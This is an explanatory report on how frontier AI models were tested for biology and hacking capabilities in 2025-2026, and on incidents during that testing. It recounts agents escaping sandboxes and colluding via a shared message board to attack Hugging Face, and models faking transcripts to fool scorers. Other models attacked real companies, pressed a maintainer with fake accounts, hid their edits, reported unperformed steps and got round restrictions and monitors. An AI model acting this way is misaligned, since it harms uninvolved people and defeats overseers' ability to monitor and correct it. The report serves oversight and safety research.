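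A second study from 2026 found a much larger effect, but on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to get the best results from them.

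The two results are compatible because a novice can copy a correct answer off a screen, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to spot mistakes, which a chatbot can only partly supply. The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence of what a beginner could make. It suggests that the exam scores of 2025 overstated the practical danger, and that the stricter protections on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent may have come earlier than necessary. But it hardly shows that the companies were wrong to be careful, because the range of uncertainty is wide and the possible harm is severe.

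A larger weakness of Active Site's trial is that its results were out of date when they appeared. Participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had replaced the models that the novices had used. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested in Phase 3, but an AI company that waited eight months for a laboratory trial would get results for a model it no longer considered its best. Researchers cannot easily speed these trials up, because they have to recruit beginners, find supervised laboratory space and wait for participants to finish the work. They must also use harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous, so even the laboratory outcome is partly a proxy for the ability to do the dangerous work. The trials may be most useful for calibrating faster tests, by showing how much a model with a given benchmark score helps a novice.

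### The UK institute's test networks

Hacking tests don't need novices, because testers can have the model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute builds such networks, known as cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April 2026, described the first complete success on a range called The Last Ones.

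An attacker on The Last Ones has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was small and weakly defended, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections rather than the industrial ones.

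Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and given access only to selected organisations, so the institute's result became public after those organisations had the model but before any general release. The institute did not say when it had run the tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a developer can't avoid the danger just by leaving hacking out of a model's training, and has to test for hacking ability even in models meant for other uses.

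The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It represents the IT systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones had contained a deliberately planted way in. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a weakness they did not know about.

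The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had beaten the network in every completed run. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
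| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even with a perfect record over 12 runs, the model's true success rate on this network could be as low as 78 percent. This follows from the reasoning behind the rule of three, since a model with that rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5 percent of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker would rarely need a third attempt.

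Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, several of which favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test did not show whether the models could escape notice or keep their access on a live network. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to navigate. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, and weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The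 institute plans to test the two separately.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that Zero Energy was not easy. But the institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, so its zero is much less certain than the Astra models' successes. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found a smaller gap on its own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 17 percent for Sol and 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges involving real software and hardware. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

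The order of testing and release differs between the three models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The institute began work on its harder networks only after its April report, and Zero Energy took five months. It therefore almost certainly tested Sol on Zero Energy after release, too late to inform the release decision, though the model failed anyway.

OpenAI's own tests caught the danger in GPT-6 Astra. The company's top hacking category, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model reaching that level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release as a result. The institute's success on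 Zero Energy confirmed the company's suspicion, but it became public only in December, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI rated the model Critical in its system card of 17 November, and the institute published its result two weeks later. OpenAI said it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky requests and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. As in biology, the tests led to a more guarded release. This time, however, the testers had seen the model carry out an attack, so the companies could no longer cite doubt about its ability to do so as part of their case for safety.

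### How a test can miss what it was built to find

Testers have to decide how long a model may work before they count an attempt as a failure. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, because these determine the computing cost. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. One recent model managed tasks of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and around 4 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who set the limit at 2.5 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that could take over the network when given more.

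The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the pattern in more detail. Each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *s*₀ is the success rate with a limit of *T*₀ tokens, and *b* is the gain from each doubling, then the rate with *T* tokens is roughly

*s*(*T*) = *s*₀ + *b* log₂(*T*/*T*₀)

The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. With 10 million tokens, the same model would succeed about 18 percent of the time. The line can't rise forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but if it is still rising when the test stops, the result is only a minimum for what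 the model can do. The models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so money is not the main obstacle. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that was once generous can start to hide most of the progress. Extra tokens help most where models can check their own work, as in programming or hacking, but on a set of health questions they soon stopped helping.

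Poor elicitation can hide a capability even when a model has plenty of computing time. On long tasks, models lose track of what they have already tried, so the institute gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work to leave room for more. Without this tool, the models might have wasted much of the larger token budget. The institute could not fully separate the effect of such tools from the model's own ability.

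Testers may also have an early version of the model. A few weeks after the first result for Claude Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer version. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones twice as often as its predecessor and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure of the improvement on The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would have a lead that large by chance about 18 percent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before. If a company keeps training its model after the outside testers have finished, it releases a version they never tested.

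Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models have nearly maxed it out, testers can tell that a capability is there but not how far it goes. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one of Irregular's three test suites at least once, which leaves little room to measure its successor. Zero Energy was saturated the first time the AI Security Institute used it. Because the two Astra models both have perfect records, only their times and costs distinguish them. Scores can also overstate a capability. *Updates on AISI's work* reports a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's hacking capability tests, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before counting the success.

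Developers place further limits on outside testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see everything and train the model further. Further training is important for finding hidden capabilities, because a little of it can bring out an ability that prompts do not. Most outside testers get only black-box access, and some get no access until the model's public release, when its safeguards may conceal what it can do.

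Outside testers also get little time. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety group, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. European guidance for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would reduce the number of missed capabilities, and describe assessments lasting more than 20 working days. Companies have reason to hesitate, because a tester could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards, and supervising long visits takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts, activity logs and restricted interfaces could control most of these risks, as they do for auditors in other industries.

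Testing time will matter more as the tasks get longer. Testers who have a week can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, but they can't watch any one copy work for a month. They also have little chance to notice a mistake, such as the setup error in Zero Energy, and repeat the runs before the model goes on sale.

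## The tests of summer 2026 that harmed outsiders

A hacking test runs without the model's usual safeguards, so it is safe only while the model stays inside the test environment. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models being tested had reached the open internet and acted against companies or people who had no part in the test.

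### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent (a model working by itself with tools) must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, a computer environment intended to block access to the internet and contact with the other agents. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

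The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. They found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service that the sandboxes shared, and then used flaws in that service to get onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks they discussed in the messages were among the 198.

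From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They also took login credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

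OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At the attack's height, over 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group. A few agents refused and left.

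The agents were trying to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

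The same belief led agents to look for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successfully faked entries, all of them minor. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Both investigations found that the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, and found little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people. Faked entries could still mislead people investigating an incident, who also rely on the transcripts.

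### Ten weeks of evidence

OpenAI's two accounts give enough dates to trace who noticed what.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team observes this and some message board activity | The observation does not reach the leaders who later handle the outage |
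| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared service and it fails | Staff open a security incident, rebuild the service and close known holes |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents regain internet access and rebuild the board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
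| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Investigators link the agents to the intrusion | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public |

The problem was visible in training by 12 May, but OpenAI did not catch it until 19 and 20 July, almost ten weeks later and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May. Agents had written a stray file to the shared service as early as 20 April, but it would have been very hard to recognize that as a warning sign at the time.

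Some of OpenAI's staff had already seen the problem, so no new test was needed to find it. The decision on 27 June to let a hacking test continue is the hardest to explain, because the responders had correctly worked out that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. When the service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or did not grasp what it meant, and they treated the outage as a security fault. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but they restarted the tests with the same model and the same impossible tasks, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

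OpenAI attributes part of the failure to how companies classify incidents. Agents conspiring through a software service did not fit neatly into either the safety or the security category, and recognising the danger took expertise from several teams. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. In late August it was still reviewing how its practices had affected the response to the early signs.

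Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Agents triggered the 19 July alert by separately attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the company might have needed Hugging Face to trace the break-in back to it.

### What the model had practised in training

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Much of a model's training consists of practice tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In one task, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and earned the reward.

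OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. The model also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, so it could have learned that both were useful.

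This is the best evidence that a gate during training could have stopped the problem. But OpenAI had improved its detection tools using what it learned from the incident, so the rise is much clearer now than it would have been in June. Most cheating in training is fairly harmless, such as finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI says it can be hard to tell a clever shortcut from a forbidden one. Wijk and colleagues could not check the training findings because they had six days on site and their agreement with the company did not cover the training phase.

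Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the link between cheating in training and attacks like this one. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Before this training, the model had misbehaved less. Anthropic had long been trying to keep such environments out of its real training. In April it froze changes to its practice environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for various faults. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had.

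### Anthropic's four incidents and two explanations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, some dating back to April. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Full transcripts of the attacks had been available for up to three months, but Anthropic did not notice the attacks until the review. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them either.

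These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, though Claude was told in its prompt that there was none. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it in the roughly one hour before the site's security system removed it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to go further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

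In July, Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (The harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) Anthropic argued that the models had been told everything was simulated and had acted accordingly. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three had stopped by itself.

Anthropic took back much of this on 9 September. While gathering transcripts for METR, its staff had found a batch that the first search missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely, and the search found nothing else as serious.

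The company now named biased reasoning and recklessness as faults in the models themselves. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model carry on, and recklessness meant being willing to risk harm to finish a task. To test whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake or reasoned with bias, researchers restarted it from points partway through its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If it had attacked only because it believed the world was simulated, stronger signs that the system was real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

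The July account had included one encouraging result, a research model that stopped its attack. When researchers used the same method on that model, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were somewhat better. It had identified the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

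Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. This concession applies well beyond this case, because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways developers look for misbehaviour. Anthropic also wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But earlier system cards had described milder examples of both faults, including a model that rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation. An outsider could therefore date the first sign of the problem to those system cards, though few readers would have predicted a real attack from them.

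Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, unlike the probing at OpenAI. In September, METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. By early December there was no sign of published findings, so the revised explanation still depends on Anthropic's own analysis.

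### AISI's test and the October report

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge across several models and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

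In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The code did not get into the project, and AISI (2026) wrote that no real-world harm resulted.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had in this case enabled the internet connection deliberately, as was then its standard practice, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's July review had found 6 bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers several models in runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, while AISI's covers one model with the connection switched on. If the figures for AISI's runs cover the same set, the other models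 misbehaved in 1 of the remaining 79, which suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this.

AISI's researchers replayed the challenge in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often justified its attacks by claiming, for invalid reasons, that the people involved were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

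In October, Anthropic described a set of less serious cases, this time from ordinary internal use as well as tests. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the hacking tests. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The October cases are harder to dismiss as a product of hacking exercises, where the model is told to attack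 something.

### A test is already a use of the model

Developers run capability tests to decide what safeguards a model will need at release. In these cases, the tests did harm before anyone made that decision. OpenAI did not intend to release its research model, so a gate that applies only to release would not have covered it. Drug trials can also cause the harm they are meant to detect, as the TGN1412 trial did, but the men in that trial had volunteered and doctors were watching them, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

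OpenAI used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged in August that its security work that year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

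OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have been enough time if someone had then stopped the run, but nobody did so when an alert went off on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a clinical hold does in a drug trial.

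Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's action before it takes effect if the model appears to be escaping its test or unexpectedly has internet access. The company found that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. A monitor that reads a model's explanations can repeat the model's errors, so developers also need checks that use only actions and network traffic.

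The companies stopped some of their work while they made these changes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and halted some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a test is sealed and that every task can be solved, to tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and to monitor each run live. Checking that tasks can be solved takes little work, and at OpenAI it might have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

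Tighter sandboxes will probably not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who said that security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

### What isolation costs

AISI left the internet connection on because real attackers use it to look things up and fetch tools. A model tested offline may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands, so sealing off every test, the obvious remedy, could lead testers to underestimate the danger. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk. As a compromise, it keeps hacking tests offline by default and considers exceptions only where testers can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits.

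Isolation probably weakens evidence about a model's behaviour more than it weakens measurements of its capability. Testers can see whether a model can take over a simulated network without connecting that network to anything. They cannot easily see how it would treat real people, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave worse, knowing that nobody will be hurt, or better, knowing that it is being tested. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower figure might therefore overstate the danger they pose in the real world, or the improvement might be partly due to the models knowing they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's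 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that knowledge or improved training made newer models behave better.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Developers who follow this advice will raise some false alarms over models that acted harmfully only because they believed the situation was simulated. They will also stop accepting this explanation, which Mythos 5 gave while it was attacking real systems.

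## Claude Mythos Preview: what a 24-hour review missed

Some months before the summer incidents, Anthropic saw similar behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview while the model was doing ordinary work for its staff. When something blocked the model from finishing a task, it sometimes got round the block by taking access that nobody had given it. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the UK institute's simulated network. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is unusually frank about what the company saw at each gate, so an outsider can follow this misbehaviour from training to release.

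### What the training records contained

Anthropic had its first chance to prevent this before training began, when it checked the practice tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. Staff fixed many flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, that they missed some and trained the model on those tasks. The company has not measured what share of the flaws this check finds.

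During training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarise each one and rate how surprising or worrying the behaviour was. Researchers then read summaries and some of the underlying transcripts. Their most notable finding was that the model sometimes got past network restrictions to download data that let it skip the work. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. The review also flagged about 0.2 percent of episodes because the model gained more access to its computer than the task allowed, for example by recovering information that the task had deliberately hidden. Telling the model not to do these things did not always work.

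Nobody could tell from these percentages, which are rates per training episode, how often the model would cheat in a working day, because office work presents different obstacles from practice tasks, lasts longer and has no automatic score to maximise. Earlier models had also cheated in training, and Mythos Preview used its internet access only to complete its current task. Anthropic wrote that the cheating had raised some concern but that it was unclear how it would carry over to real use. Staff also had only part of this evidence by 24 February, because the percentages cover most of the training run, which continued after that date.

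The transcripts also left out some of the model's reasoning. In a small number of episodes, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs, absent from its written reasoning, that it was working out how a grader would score it and, in one case, how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

### The new gate before internal use

Anthropic used to give staff a new version of a model as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessor that Anthropic worried a misaligned model could act against the company from inside its own systems, so it added a gate. For 24 hours, only a small testing group had access to the first usable version. Anthropic also kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, which let a model run commands and edit files.

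Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks on the model in parallel. They had another AI model pose as users and try to provoke misbehaviour, then repeated this while suppressing the tested model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. They checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming in capability tests, how much it could work out without writing anything down, and how well it could evade safeguards. They also replayed a week of real prompts that staff had sent to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own parameters or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

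The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. The model had refused to help with the thefts even under pressure, and once, instead of following malicious instructions it had received, it told a user about them.

The checks found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or handed in mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. But the worst behaviour was discovered only after staff had started using the model.

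### What internal use revealed

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In several, early versions obtained things that staff had deliberately withheld, including login credentials that the models found by inspecting a computer's memory. One version posted internal technical material on a public website, though the employee it was working for had not wanted it published. Another was asked to stop a single test and stopped every similar test running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful.

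In a few cases the model also hid what it had done. One early version found a way to edit files without permission, then kept its edits out of the project's change history. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during such episodes, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. They concluded that it had recognised its actions as deceptive, even where its written reasoning left this unclear.

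In the best-known incident, which happened during a test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher received an unexpected email. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic also had AI models search the logs of internal use afterward. The rates in the table come from this monitoring. A completion is a single model response, and a long working session contains many.

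| Behaviour found by monitoring | Published rate | Fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and then "finding" it | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1 in 500,000 |
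| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1 in 500,000 |

These are all upper limits, so the true rates may be much lower. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe, involved early versions of the model. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. It found no clear dishonesty or cover-ups when monitoring the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The final version had also been in use for only part of the six weeks between 24 February and the announcement, so its rarest failures had less time to appear.

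The problem was therefore first visible in training and caught in internal use. That was early enough to change the model before most outsiders had it, but early versions already had access to the company's systems, and some had gone to outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents.

### Why the checks missed it

Anthropic later looked into why the 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour. One reason was that the recklessness tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, and long sessions are hard to simulate. The auditing model has to make up what the tested model sees, and it struggles to keep this convincing for long. Fialuridine's developers had a similar problem, because their trials lasted four weeks and the drug's worst effects took about three months to appear.

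Some of the worst behaviour was also too rare to find without a great many transcripts. The small testing group could not try the variety of tasks that a whole company would, but the gate was meant to keep that group small. With only a day, the testers concentrated on the most blatant faults. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the checks on an even earlier version to sort out technical problems.

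Some rough arithmetic shows how much of the miss came from small numbers. For its main behavioural audit, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions on each model: two investigator models each work through about 1,150 scenarios. Suppose that each session counted as one completion, and that a behaviour occurred in 1 completion in 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,300 ≈ 21 percent

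If a behaviour occurred in 1 completion in 500,000, the testers' chance of seeing it would be less than half a percent. By the rule of three, they would need about 1.5 million completions to raise that chance to 95 percent.

But sessions and completions are different units, and one session can include dozens of conversations. If each session contained 50 completions, the audit would cover 115,000 completions. It should then find about 11 cases of the more common behaviour, but would still have only about a 21 percent chance of finding any case of the rarer one. The investigators also choose scenarios likely to provoke misbehaviour, which should raise the rates above those in everyday work.

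The audit's small size is therefore a good explanation for why it missed the rare dishonesty, but a weaker one for why it missed the attempts to get round restrictions. An audit of this size could well have found those attempts if its scenarios had resembled long working sessions. Running the same short scenarios ten times might not have helped much.

Replaying a week of real prompts did not solve this either, because those prompts dated from before staff had the new model. Once staff had it, they gave it broader tasks and checked on it less often, which the old prompts could not reflect.

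### A better-behaved model that posed more risk

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, by almost all of its measures, but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. To explain this, Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. It often works in ways that users find hard to follow, and users who trust it tend to give it more freedom and watch it less.

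The expected harm from misbehaviour is roughly

number of tasks × chance of misbehaviour per task × average harm when it happens

Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it four times as many tasks and each failure does three times the damage. The expected harm is then six times as great (4 × ½ × 3). Behaviour tests mostly measure the rate of misbehaviour. Because they give each model the same scenarios to make the comparison fair, they cannot show that staff will trust the better model with more work.

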